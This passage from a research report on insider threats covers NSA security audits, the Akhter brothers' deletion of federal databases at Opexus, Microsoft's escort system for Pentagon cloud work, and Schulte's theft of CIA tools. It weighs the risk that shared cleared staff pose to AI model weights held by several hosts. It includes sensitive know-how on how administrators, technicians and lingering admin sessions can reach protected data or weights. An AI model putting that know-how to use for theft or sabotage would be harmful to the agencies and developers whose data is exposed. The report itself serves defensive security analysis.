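The auditors also disagreed with NSA about bag searches. They found that NSA had carried out fewer random inspections at its entrances and exits after starting an initiative on such inspections. NSA replied that they had left out another kind of exit inspection, which contractors conducted without metal detectors, and that the total had risen with those included. NSA may have been right about the total, but a search without a metal detector is less likely to find a thumb drive.

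NSA's inspector general also kept finding faults in controls that Secure-the-Net was supposed to have fixed. In July 2019, Defense One (2019) reported that the inspector general had found that two-person access did not properly protect data centers and equipment rooms, that NSA did not properly scan removable media for viruses, and that its security plans for individual systems were often inaccurate or incomplete. *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022) describes a later report that listed the same three problems. NSA had also not yet acted on earlier recommendations about policing removable media.

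By then, more than eight years had passed since Snowden's disclosures. The repeated finding on two-person access is especially significant because an inspector can stand at the door of a server room and see whether people go in alone, which makes this control among the easier ones to check.

NSA's managers have not usually disputed such findings. NSA (2018) announced that they agreed with all of the inspector general's recommendations, and the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2021 records that they agreed with all those made in that period. The delay was in carrying out the recommendations.

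The inspector general's 2024 review of NSA's information security scored nine areas for maturity. All nine reached at least level 2, meaning that NSA had defined policies and procedures, AFCEA reported. Only two reached level 4, which the inspector general counts as effective. These scores cover information security as a whole, and NSA does not appear to have published how many privileged users it has now, or whether the number ever fell.

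## Opexus: two engineers with access to many agencies' data, 2025

On 18 February 2025 Opexus, a software company in Washington, fired two of its engineers, the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, on a video call. According to prosecutors, Muneeb then spent about an hour deleting some 96 databases that the company hosted for federal agencies. This is the closest recent example of one staff serving many separate customers. It involved civilian government records, not compartmented intelligence, and neither brother seems to have had the kind of clearance that Snowden and Martin held. But the agencies were meant to be separate, and all relied on the same company's engineers.

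### What the company held

Opexus sells programs for managing government records. Its FOIAXpress program tracks requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public ask for government documents, and its eCASE program manages audits and investigations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company served more than 45 federal agencies. Some agencies kept their data on Opexus's servers in Ashburn, Virginia, while others ran the software on their own servers.

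Much of this material is sensitive, though not compartmented. An agency answering a FOIA request may upload a complete document to black out parts of it, and an inspector general's case file may identify the person who reported a fraud.

### Two engineers with criminal records

Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024. Both had pleaded guilty in June 2015 to conspiring to commit wire fraud and to break into private and government computers. A judge sentenced Muneeb to three years and three months in prison and Sohaib to two years.

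Some of those crimes involved access that earlier employers had given them. Bloomberg News' *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025) reports that Sohaib, then a support contractor at the State Department, took passport and visa information, including that of a federal agent who was investigating him. The brothers also planned to install a device there for remote access to the department's systems, but it broke while Sohaib was installing it. Federal Times' *Twins sentenced for hacking into State Department networks* (2015) describes how Muneeb used a job at a Maryland data company to get into its database of federal contracts, which helped the brothers steer work to their side business. He then lied about this in a government background investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice called their efforts against the State Department a threat to national security.

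Opexus did not find any of this before hiring them. It said its background checks covered seven years, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*. A seven-year check in October 2023 would have reached back only to October 2016, more than a year after the guilty pleas. But Muneeb was probably still in prison then, and The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info* adds that he later served more time for repeatedly violating the terms of his release. A check of his employment over those seven years should therefore have shown a gap. CyberScoop also pointed out that an internet search for either brother's name would have revealed their convictions.

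Sohaib told Bloomberg News that Opexus had hired him on the understanding that he would get the clearances he needed. He said he never received them, so the company kept moving him from task to task. These moves may have led to privilege creep, but no public document lists either brother's permissions.

### One customer's background check

One of those tasks was for the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank deposit insurer that used eCASE. The task would have let Sohaib see sensitive bank data, so the FDIC required its own background check. Five people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg News that FDIC officials learned of the convictions and warned Opexus's chief information security officer that the brothers were insider threats. Opexus has not said how it found out. The Justice Department has confirmed only that the company fired both men after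 discovering Sohaib's conviction.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, the FDIC's warning reached the employer and the employer acted on it, unlike the CIA's warning about Snowden. But the FDIC's check decided only whether Sohaib could work for the FDIC. He had already spent almost eleven months at Opexus, where he could reach the data of other agencies that were relying, at least for him, on the company's weaker check. A customer gains little from strict vetting if vendor engineers it has not vetted can also reach its data.

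It is not publicly known when the FDIC gave its warning, or how long the brothers kept their access afterwards. They were still using it on 1 February, when, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination. Opexus maintained the website where people filed these complaints. Sohaib looked up the password in the EEOC's database and gave it to his brother, and it was then used to open the person's e-mail account.

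This was partly a design fault. Well-designed systems store passwords only as hashes, a scrambled form that even an administrator cannot read. It was not a failure to remove old access, because Sohaib was still employed and had a working account.

### The afternoon of 18 February 2025

The grand jury set out the sequence almost minute by minute. All times are approximate.

| Time | Event, according to the indictment |
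|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus fires both brothers and disables Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb gets in and tells him so |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of one agency's database and deletes it |
| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a live database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) |
| 5:52 p.m. | He has deleted about 96 databases |
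| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | He copies about 1,805 EEOC files from his company laptop to a USB drive |

Deleting 96 databases in 56 minutes averages one every 35 seconds. At that rate, Muneeb could have deleted about 17 even if someone at Opexus had noticed the first deletion and taken ten minutes to find and close the account.

Opexus's own report, which Bloomberg News reviewed, found that the brothers had kept administrative access during "offboarding", the process of removing a departing employee from a company's systems. The grand jury alleged more specifically that Opexus had cut off Sohaib but not Muneeb. Sohaib tried to connect five minutes after his dismissal and could not, which shows that the control works when a company applies it. But disabling his account was of little use while he was talking to his brother, who still had access. Ars Technica's *Fired hacker twins forget to end Teams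 recording, capture own crimes* (2026) reported that investigators know some of what the brothers said because they left a Microsoft Teams video-call recording running. At 5:14 p.m. Sohaib predicted that the authorities would "probably raid this place".

Accounts of the deletions differ. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in the weeks afterwards for a law firm that had advised Opexus's owner. According to Mandiant, Muneeb started while still on the call, deleting a database belonging to the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal property and purchasing, and then 33 more. Prosecutors later put the total almost three times as high, perhaps because investigators found more deletions. The accounts also differ on timing, perhaps only because the call continued after the brothers heard they had lost their jobs. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote in its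 announcement of Sohaib's conviction that the deletions took several hours, but the times in the indictment are more specific and probably more reliable.

Muneeb already had administrative access to the databases, so he did not need much skill to delete them. Prosecutors allege that the brothers asked an AI tool for database commands they did not know. An agency that reviewed Mandiant's work described their methods as typical of foreign governments' hackers, according to Bloomberg News, but that seems to overstate their skill.

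FOIAXpress and eCASE both stopped working temporarily, and some data was permanently lost. Several agencies told people who had filed FOIA requests that everything submitted in the four days from 14 February had been lost. The U.S. Export-Import Bank reported that its outage affected requests submitted up to 18 March. Some requests that had arrived days before the deletions were lost, probably because the last usable backup dated from 14 February.

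### The outcome in court

Police arrested the brothers on 3 December 2025. Both had denied wrongdoing to Bloomberg earlier that year, and Muneeb had said anything he did was for work. On 15 April 2026, Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*.

Sohaib nearly pleaded guilty too. He had signed a plea agreement and a statement of facts that day, after the judge let the brothers talk during a break. But when the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, he said "no" and withdrew. He then decided to represent himself, and later argued that he had felt pressured, mainly by watching his brother plead guilty. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), the judge replied that Sohaib had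 signed before his brother's plea. The judge allowed prosecutors to use the signed statement at trial, as long as they did not mention the plea.

On 7 May 2026, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms. The firearms charge was unrelated to Opexus and arose because a convicted felon may not own guns. The grand jury had also charged him with witness tampering in the firearms investigation, but the U.S. Department of Justice did not mention that charge when it announced the verdict.

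Sohaib faces up to 21 years in prison. The court had scheduled his sentencing for 9 September 2026 but seems to have postponed it. By 10 July, the U.S. Department of Justice's page about the case listed only one date, 16 December, for a sentencing hearing, and did not specify which brother it was for. Neither brother appears to have been sentenced by early December 2026.

### Data from named agencies

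The verdict and the plea resolve only some of the prosecutors' allegations. The indictment charges Muneeb with exactly two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, so those are almost certainly the counts he admitted. They concern the DHS database, the EEOC's information and the later misuse of stolen passwords. The table separates these from claims that no court has tested.

| Agency | What happened to its data | Status |
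|---|---|---|
| DHS | Muneeb deleted a live database | Admitted |
| EEOC | Sohaib passed on one complainant's password | Proved at trial |
| EEOC | Muneeb took information, about 1,805 files by the prosecutors' count | Theft admitted, number alleged |
| EEOC | Muneeb took and misused complaint-site logins, about 5,400 by the prosecutors' count | Fraud admitted, number alleged |
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Muneeb took tax and identity data on at least 450 people, at least 100 confidential reports and hundreds of FOIA requests | Alleged |
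| GSA | Muneeb deleted a database | Mandiant's finding |

The U.S. Department of Justice attributed the total of 96 databases to court records and evidence presented at Sohaib's trial, so the figure has stronger support than a bare allegation. But a jury's verdict on a charge does not confirm every number presented at trial.

The alleged IRS theft could be the most harmful to other agencies. According to the grand jury, the confidential reports analyzed how other agencies protected the tax information they held, including weaknesses in those protections. Anyone who read the reports would learn where to attack agencies that may never have been Opexus customers. Muneeb's guilty plea does not seem to cover this theft or several charges of aggravated identity theft. At the time of the brothers' arrest, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government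 Databases* listed a mandatory minimum of two years for each aggravated identity theft charge.

Muneeb could still use the stolen EEOC passwords after Opexus fired him, because closing his account did not remove the copies. The same was true of the papers in Harold Martin's house. Many people use one password for several websites, and prosecutors allege that Muneeb tried the stolen ones elsewhere and got into hundreds of e-mail accounts. One of the wire fraud counts concerns a flight he booked with a victim's airline miles on 1 December 2025, more than nine months after his dismissal and two days before his arrest. Investigators had seized the brothers' devices in March, but he evidently still had a copy of the data or had since obtained another.

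The U.S. Department of Justice also alleges that Muneeb possessed about 1.2 million e-mail addresses, along with names, street addresses, phone numbers and password hashes. It has not said which system the data came from.

### Which separation failed

The agencies were independent customers, each with its own leaders, duties and inspector general, and an IRS employee presumably could not open a complaint filed with the EEOC. But both agencies' databases were on Opexus's servers, and one engineer who helped run those servers could reach both from a single laptop.

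Opexus had apparently created this access on purpose. Bloomberg News reported that the brothers' work included case management for the IRS, the Energy and Defense Departments, and the DHS inspector general. The arrangement was efficient for the company because these customers used the same programs, so an engineer who fixed a fault for one could fix it for the rest. Muneeb's one job gave him access to many agencies' data at once, so he did not have to change jobs, as Martin did, or copy other agencies' documents into a collection of his own, as Snowden did.

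It is less certain that the brothers could reach everything Opexus hosted. Prosecutors have not published a list of the 96 databases or the agencies that owned them. Two inspector general offices led the investigation and 15 others worked on it, which suggests that the damage was widespread.

On the evening of the dismissal, Sohaib e-mailed dozens of federal employees, warning them that Opexus used uncleared staff and that everyone reached the databases with the same username and password. A shared login could explain how access was so broad. If he was right, disabling one person's account would not have been enough to cut off their access, because they would still have known the shared password. Sohaib had just lost his job and had good reason to embarrass the company, so his word alone is poor evidence. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the FBI was looking into the claims,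 but the FBI has not published a conclusion.

Some customers instead ran Opexus's software on their own servers and controlled who could log in. Prosecutors do not allege that either brother damaged these customers' data, though this may only mean that the brothers did not try. The brothers did keep some government equipment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Two days after his dismissal, Muneeb allegedly made at least three attempts to get into a DHS laptop, and he later drove to Texas with an identity card that a federal agency had issued. When a vendor dismisses an engineer who works for many customers, each customer may also have accounts to close and equipment to collect.

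Encryption, with each agency keeping its own keys, would have stopped Muneeb from reading the records but not from deleting them. To prevent deletion, Opexus would have had to assign different engineers to different customers, or require a second person to approve deleting a live database. It would also have needed backups that the same engineers could not reach.

### What Opexus said and changed

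Opexus has admitted mistakes in hiring and firing the twins. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that its background checks had met government and industry standards, but that "additional diligence should have been applied", and that the company had not handled the terminations appropriately. Opexus has since extended its standard background check to cover ten years instead of seven, added other safeguards to its hiring process and retrained its human resources staff on dismissals. The people who hired the twins no longer work at the company. Opexus also said it had helped customers restore their data.

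Opexus had been less open with its customers at the time. It told them in one e-mail that there was no evidence that the former employees had taken sensitive customer information. Mandiant found that Muneeb's account had copied 1,805 files to a USB drive, and analysts at one affected agency wrote that this contradiction raised serious concerns about the company's integrity, according to Bloomberg News. Opexus may have written the e-mail before it knew about the files. Either way, the agencies depended heavily on the company for information as well as storage. The servers and their logs belonged to Opexus, so an agency could not easily check for itself what an engineer had done with its data.

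The ten-year check would have found the brothers' convictions when Opexus hired them, because the convictions were then eight to nine years old. They are now more than eleven years old, so the same check could miss them if the brothers applied today. A longer check is an improvement, but any fixed limit will miss older convictions.

Better offboarding would have made more difference. Muneeb could not have deleted the databases that evening if Opexus had disabled both brothers' accounts before the call began and they had known no shared password. But better offboarding would not have stopped Sohaib from looking up the EEOC password on 1 February, when he was still an employee. It might not have protected the 1,805 EEOC files either, because they were already on Muneeb's laptop and he needed only a USB drive to copy them. Prosecutors have not said when he copied the IRS records, so he may have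 copied them before his dismissal.

None of the specific changes Opexus has announced would limit how many customers' data one engineer can reach, though the company may have made such a change without announcing it. A few days after the deletions, a company official told employees that Opexus would take "a deep, hard look at who should have access to what", according to a recording that Bloomberg News reviewed.

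## Cleared staff in commercial cloud data centers

Engineers at a single company, Opexus, could reach the data of many agencies. A developer who splits a model among several hosts no longer depends on one company, but the hosts may still employ the same people. That is more likely if few people have both the clearance and the skill to run the servers. Microsoft's "digital escorts", revealed by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica in July 2025, are a partial test of this. Microsoft needed cleared workers for a large government cloud and found many of them through staffing firms.

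### Microsoft's digital escorts

The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft maintains its cloud with engineers around the world, including in China. For nearly a decade, the company got around the requirement by having cleared Americans, called escorts, supervise foreign engineers who worked on Pentagon systems. These systems held unclassified information, but some of it directly supported military operations.

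When a system needed work, an engineer in China filed a ticket and an escort in the United States picked it up. The two met on Microsoft Teams, where the engineer sent commands and the escort entered them into the federal cloud, often by copying and pasting. The job might be to update a firewall, install a bug fix or look through logs.

Microsoft began hiring escorts in about 2016 through contacts at the defense company Lockheed Martin, and later turned to other subcontractors. ProPublica used LinkedIn profiles to identify at least two of them, Insight Global and ASM Research, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. One anonymous escort at Insight Global said the firm's team had roughly 50 people and handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. Other firms also supplied escorts, so the total number was probably higher.

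In January 2025 Insight Global advertised for an escort at a starting wage of $18 an hour, or about $37,000 a year for full-time work. The main requirement was a valid secret clearance, and the advertisement listed particular technical skills only as "highly preferred" or "nice to have". The anonymous escort said that people got these jobs "because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers." Many escorts were former military personnel, and some had little coding experience.

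Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, said that if an engineer ran a script called "fix_servers.sh" that actually did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". He thought such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that the escort's presence at least provided "a recording and a witness".

Microsoft said its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems and that it trained escorts to protect sensitive data. It also had an internal review process called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States checked whether a request was safe. Microsoft used automated code reviews as well. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the system, said these controls and the audit logs left minimal risk. Insight Global said it assessed candidates' technical abilities in interviews.

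These other layers may well have caught some malicious commands, but they don't make the escort a good supervisor. Escorting is a form of two-person control, which works only if the second person can tell a proper action from an improper one. Telling them apart is harder with an unfamiliar command than with a bulk transfer of documents like Snowden's. The government's standards for on-site maintenance, which ProPublica quoted, require escorts to be "technically qualified" as well as cleared.

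Nobody has shown that any of the engineers or escorts stole data or damaged a system. ProPublica wrote that it was hard to know whether escorted engineers had ever carried out an attack. The case is evidence of weak supervision and of how a large company staffs its government cloud, but not of theft like that committed by Snowden, Martin and the Akhters.

The escorts are more relevant to bridging than the engineers in China, who caused most of the alarm, because the escorts had the accounts. An escort who could enter an engineer's commands could presumably also enter her own, within whatever limits Microsoft had set.

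### What was scarce

Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who presented the idea of using escorts to federal officials, told ProPublica that the Pentagon had also raised the possibility of Microsoft hiring American citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He said the extra labor costs would have made moving to the cloud prohibitively expensive for the government, and called escorts "the path of least resistance".

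Crowley was defending a decision he had helped make, and he was talking about cost, not an absolute shortage of people. The pay of $18 an hour also suggests that people with a secret clearance and no special skills were fairly easy to find, since a company that struggles to fill a job usually has to offer more. About a million contractors hold clearances. Microsoft lacked cleared people who also understood its cloud and would work for what it was willing to pay.

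Some of that knowledge exists only inside Microsoft. According to Erickson, only the people who worked on the underlying cloud services would know how to fix them if something went wrong. An engineer with this knowledge is not immediately useful to Amazon, whose systems are different, so the most specialized engineers are perhaps the least likely to serve two hosts in the same year. Workers who replace disks, repair cooling equipment or escort visitors can do much the same job at any company's data center, so they are the most likely to be shared if competing hosts share any workers.

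Stricter vetting could make each worker more trustworthy but also increase the sharing of staff between hosts. Suppose 2,000 technicians in a region can do a job and four hosts each need 100 of them. The hosts can easily hire different people. If a new rule requires a clearance that only 300 of the technicians hold, the hosts will have to fill 400 jobs from a pool of 300. Until more people are cleared, some jobs will stay empty or some people will work for two hosts.

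### The Pentagon's response

Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, had warned the Pentagon before the story appeared. In 2024 he complained to a Defense Department hotline and to several members of Congress. His complaint reached the inspector general of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks and sets its rules for cloud companies. The inspector general interviewed him, closed the case that August and referred the matter to DISA's managers. When ProPublica asked about escorts the following year, a DISA spokesperson at first could not find anyone at the agency who had heard of them.

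Within days of publication, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for Pentagon systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access the department's systems, as ProPublica reported. A Pentagon memorandum of 18 July 2025 ordered a review of cloud companies' programs against insider threats, according to GovWin's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors*.

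In August, Hegseth sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern about what the Department of Defense called a breach of trust. He also ordered an outside audit of the escort program and a separate investigation into whether anyone in it had harmed the code of the Pentagon's cloud systems. In December, the Pentagon did not respond to ProPublica's questions about the status of these inquiries.

In September 2025, DISA barred cloud companies from using staff based in China but still allowed escorted engineers from "non-adversarial countries". ProPublica quoted the new requirement that escorts "must be technically qualified in the code/system or technology" to which they give access. Companies also had to keep logs that identified the escort and the engineer and recorded each command.

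Congress then put the ban into law. Section 1692 of the defense policy act that President Trump signed in December 2025 bars people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the Pentagon's cloud systems. The ban applies even if an American citizen supervises them, according to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025). The law required the defense secretary to brief Congress on the changes by 1 June 2026 and then every year for three years.

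DISA revised its rules again on 30 June 2026. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), an analysis by a firm that helps cloud companies comply with them, quotes DISA's statement, printed in capitals, that all of a provider's personnel with access to its information systems count as administrators. InfusionPoints reads this as covering contractors, vendors and on-call staff as well as the company's own engineers. In its reading, companies may still escort a cleaner or a delivery driver through a server room, but anyone who can run commands, see protected information or provide technical support must now be vetted, even if escorted. If that is right, Microsoft's old system would now break the rules regardless of which country the engineers were in.

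InfusionPoints sells advice on this subject, so it has a reason to stress how demanding the rules are, and it acknowledges that "access" is open to interpretation. But it agrees with the aim of the revision and objects mainly to the pace, because companies cannot control how fast the government investigates people. While they wait, an obvious solution is to hire someone who has already passed an investigation for another cloud company.

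These changes deal with an engineer's nationality, an escort's competence and the vetting of everyone involved. Judging by published accounts, they don't address whether an escort or technician also works for a competitor.

### Classified clouds

The escorted engineers worked on clouds for unclassified data. Secret and top secret data must go into separate clouds, which have stricter rules on staff.

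Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle all sell classified cloud services. According to Microsoft, its Secret cloud has three dedicated regions (each a data center or group of data centers) that are more than 500 miles apart and connected directly to classified networks. Its Top Secret regions are air-gapped, with no connection to the public internet, and opened with 60 cloud services, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft launches top secret Azure cloud region for US intelligence community*. Amazon already had a Top Secret service for 17 intelligence organizations, including the CIA and NSA, when it opened a Secret region for them, according to ITPro's *AWS stores US spy agency data in Secret Region*.

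Like the customers of Opexus, Amazon's 17 customers all depend on one company's administrators, but their data is much more sensitive. Amazon's administrators have the clearances that the Akhters never received, and Amazon presumably divides their access far more carefully than Opexus did.

Frontier AI models have been running in these clouds since at least 2024. In May of that year, Microsoft announced that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated Top Secret cloud. In November, Anthropic and the data company Palantir announced that Claude models would run in a Secret-level system on Amazon's servers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much more capable models. Running a model ordinarily requires all of its weights, so the copies in these clouds were probably complete. An engineer who could extract one would not need access to a second host to get the whole model.

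### What clearances the technicians need

DISA divides cloud systems into impact levels. Level 2 covers public or nearly public information, levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified information, and level 6 covers classified information up to secret. Other policies govern top secret clouds. A level 6 cloud must use dedicated equipment in facilities approved for classified work, according to STIG Viewer (2024), a site that republishes the Pentagon's technical rules.

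DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (January 2025 version) gives the most detailed public account of the rules on staff. It specifies background investigations by tier. Tier 3 is for a secret clearance, and Tier 5 is for top secret. Tiers 2 and 4 are for positions of public trust that don't involve classified information.

| Person | Unclassified cloud, level 5 | Secret cloud, level 6 |
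|---|---|---|
| Cleaner or repair worker with no account | Tier 2, or an escort | Tier 3, or an escort |
| Administrator without access to customers' data | Tier 2 | At least Tier 3 |
| Administrator whose actions could affect the whole government | Tier 4, if she can reach customers' data | Tier 5 |
| Junior administrator with temporary or limited rights, supervised by someone with the fuller investigation | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |

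Everyone with access to a level 6 system must be an American citizen. According to InfusionPoints, the June 2026 revision replaced the lower tiers with Tier 3 for anyone with access to a level 4 or 5 system.

Under the arrangement in the last row of the table, a company needs fewer of the scarcest workers, because a few people with the most thorough investigation can supervise a larger number with a lesser one. DISA also requires a company with a Secret cloud to have at least five employees with a Tier 5 investigation, so that they can attend higher-level meetings with the government. Five is only a minimum, but it suggests that the number of employees with a Tier 5 investigation can be small.

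DISA's rules also let an agency accept another agency's vetting of the cloud company's staff instead of doing its own. The section on personnel covers citizenship, investigations and training, but it does not prohibit an administrator from working for two cloud companies or require a company to ask whether she does.

### What an engineer can reach

Cloud companies generally do not approve their staff to see customers' data, because the staff have no need to know it. But DISA acknowledges that staff "can potentially gain access to the information through their duties." How much data they can reach depends mainly on whether they physically handle the equipment or work through a console.

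A building engineer or cleaner can enter the server room but has no account. She can reach whatever is not locked, and at three NSA sites in 2016 the auditors found the server cabinets open. A hardware technician opens the machines to replace disks, circuit boards and cables. Either could in principle carry a disk out.

A stolen disk is little use if the customer has encrypted the data and stored the key elsewhere. Cloud software also spreads data across many disks and moves it around, which can make its physical location "difficult or impossible to ascertain", according to DISA. A technician who wanted one customer's files might not know which disk to take, though the files are easier to find if the customer has dedicated machines.

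An administrator with a management console has much broader access. She can start, stop and copy many customers' virtual machines without entering the building. She may also control the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines and keeps them separate. Disk encryption protects less against her, because a copy of a running machine's memory may contain both the data and the key.

DISA tries to limit this by requiring cloud companies to keep their own staff away from customers' encryption keys. A company must encrypt stored keys, let only the process that needs a key use it, and delete the readable version from memory as soon as possible. Some processors also encrypt data in memory while a program is using it, so that even someone who controls the hypervisor cannot read it. Researchers showed in 2025 that people with physical access to a machine can defeat some of these hardware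 protections, so they guard better against remote administrators than against technicians who can reach the server.

When a model's weights are split among several hosts, the risk from staff depends on whether each host only stores its part or also runs it. A part stored as a backup can stay encrypted for years, with the key kept at the developer's own offices. An engineer who copied the parts from every host could not read them without the keys. If the hosts run the model together, each computing some of its layers, the weights must be readable inside the processors whenever the model is in use. Hardware technicians then become a serious risk, and they are also the workers competing hosts could most easily share.

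A developer who put one share in each of Microsoft's three Secret regions would be fairly safe from any single technician, because the regions are more than 500 miles apart and nobody can routinely repair machines in all three. But an administrator whose console covered all three regions could reach every share from one desk. If the developer instead used two competing hosts in the same town, the consoles would be separate, but a technician could work for one host on weekdays and the other at weekends. Northern Virginia, where Opexus had its servers, has many companies' data centers within a short drive of one another.

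### Whether competing hosts share staff

TechHQ reported that Microsoft's government cloud regions had their own staff, all American citizens, and network cables separate from those of the commercial cloud. This would prevent someone at Microsoft's commercial data centers from reaching the government ones, but not stop a contractor from working in both Microsoft's and Amazon's government regions.

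The escort case also shows that such descriptions can be incomplete, since foreign engineers were guiding work on Microsoft's Pentagon systems through the escorts. Microsoft later confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in GCC, a government cloud whose users included parts of the Justice and Treasury departments. ProPublica did not report whether Insight Global's escorts served both clouds.

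The staffing firms are the most plausible link between competitors, though ProPublica's reporting does not show that either Insight Global or Accenture's ASM Research supplied workers to another cloud company. Both are independent companies that can supply workers to anyone, and a person with a clearance and escorting experience at Microsoft would be a natural candidate for a similar job elsewhere. ProPublica could not establish whether Microsoft's competitors use escorts. Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record, and Oracle did not respond.

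The premise that a small pool of cleared engineers serves several cloud hosts is plausible but unproven. ProPublica found small teams, hired for their clearances through outside firms, with access to a cloud that many parts of the Pentagon used. It did not find any of these teams working for two competing clouds. Official counts of clearance holders don't separate data-center workers from other contractors, so they can't be used to test the premise.

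Two hosts can also share staff through a landlord. DISA requires cloud companies to provide audit reports from their subcontractors, including any data centers that house their equipment. For Secret clouds in shared spaces, it requires everyone to have at least the background investigation needed to enter the room. DISA evidently expects some cloud companies to operate inside other companies' buildings. If two hosts rent space in the same building, the landlord's repair staff may be able to enter both server rooms.

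A customer would have trouble learning from the documents that cloud companies give the government whether two of them used the same staffing firm. Microsoft's 125-page security plan of February 2025, obtained by ProPublica, describes escorts in a few paragraphs. It does not mention that the engineers they supervised could be foreigners in other countries, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing firm. Comparing the plan with a competitor's would therefore not have shown whether both companies used Insight Global. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Pentagon, called the situation a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

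Outside assessors are supposed to check these plans, but cloud companies choose and pay their own assessors. Microsoft's assessor, Kratos, said it determines whether a company has documented its controls accurately, and denied that clients could buy a favorable result. It did not say whether Microsoft's plan had been accurate. Microsoft said it had shown the escort process to Kratos but had not shown it directly to federal officials.

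The federal program that vets cloud services has also authorized a Microsoft product whose security its reviewers said they could not vouch for. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*, found that Microsoft had for years failed to explain fully how it protects sensitive information as it moves from server to server. If the government could not get a full explanation, an AI developer with less bargaining power may find it hard to learn which technicians can access its weights.

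The logs that DISA has required since September 2025 name each escort, so the Pentagon could find an escort who worked for two cloud companies if it collected every company's logs and compared the names. But each company keeps its own logs, and these record commands, so a technician who only replaces disks would not appear in them. To find her, someone would also have to compare the hosts' building entry records.

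## Employee insiders and what the cases have in common

Joshua Schulte, who stole the CIA's hacking tools in 2016, was a CIA employee working on the agency's own network, whereas Edward Snowden, Harold Martin and the Akhter brothers all worked for private companies. His case is therefore the best test of whether contracting is the problem.

### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's hacking tools

From 2012 to 2016 Schulte wrote software at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which spies on foreign governments and terrorist groups by breaking into their computers. For a time he was also one of the administrators of a server and a set of programs that the developers used. *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, gives the prosecutors' account of what he did, based on court documents and trial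 evidence.

In March 2016, after disputes between Schulte and another developer, managers moved him to a different branch and took him off one of his projects. In April he used his administrator powers to restore his control of that project. The center's leaders found out, warned him, and ordered that administrator rights pass from the developers, including Schulte, to another division.

This was a sensible response, but Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on one of the servers before he lost his rights. Many systems check a user's rights at login, so an open session keeps them until somebody ends it. On 20 April, after the other developers had left, Schulte used the session to restore his old privileges, break into the backups and copy the center's development archives. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archives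 from his home computer to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them as Vault 7 on 7 March 2017.

The CIA set up a task force to find out what had gone wrong. Part of its report became evidence in a court case about the stolen tools, and Senator Ron Wyden then obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history and described security practices at the center as "woefully lax".

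The center had not compartmented most of its sensitive cyber weapons, so developers could reach tools that their work did not require. It had no effective controls on removable media, and it left old data available to users indefinitely. Users also shared administrator-level passwords, so logs could show that an account had been used but not who had used it. Prosecutors said Schulte relied on his open session, so the shared passwords may not have been essential to the theft.

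The network nevertheless met all the CIA's requirements at the time. The agency monitored its main office network well but let the units that ran separate "mission systems" decide how far to police themselves. Its security reviews and training for privileged users covered the office network but not people like the center's developers. Wyden argued that Congress was wrong to exempt intelligence agencies from federal cybersecurity rules on the assumption that they would do better without them. The task force's findings give his argument some support, although NSA did have rules after 2013 and was slow to carry them out.

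The CIA did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced it more than ten months later. The task force admitted that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

The task force estimated that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It could not be more precise because nobody had been monitoring what users did on the network. It also converted these figures into 11.6 million to 2.2 billion pages of text, but page counts are no more helpful here than in Martin's case, since much of the material was software.

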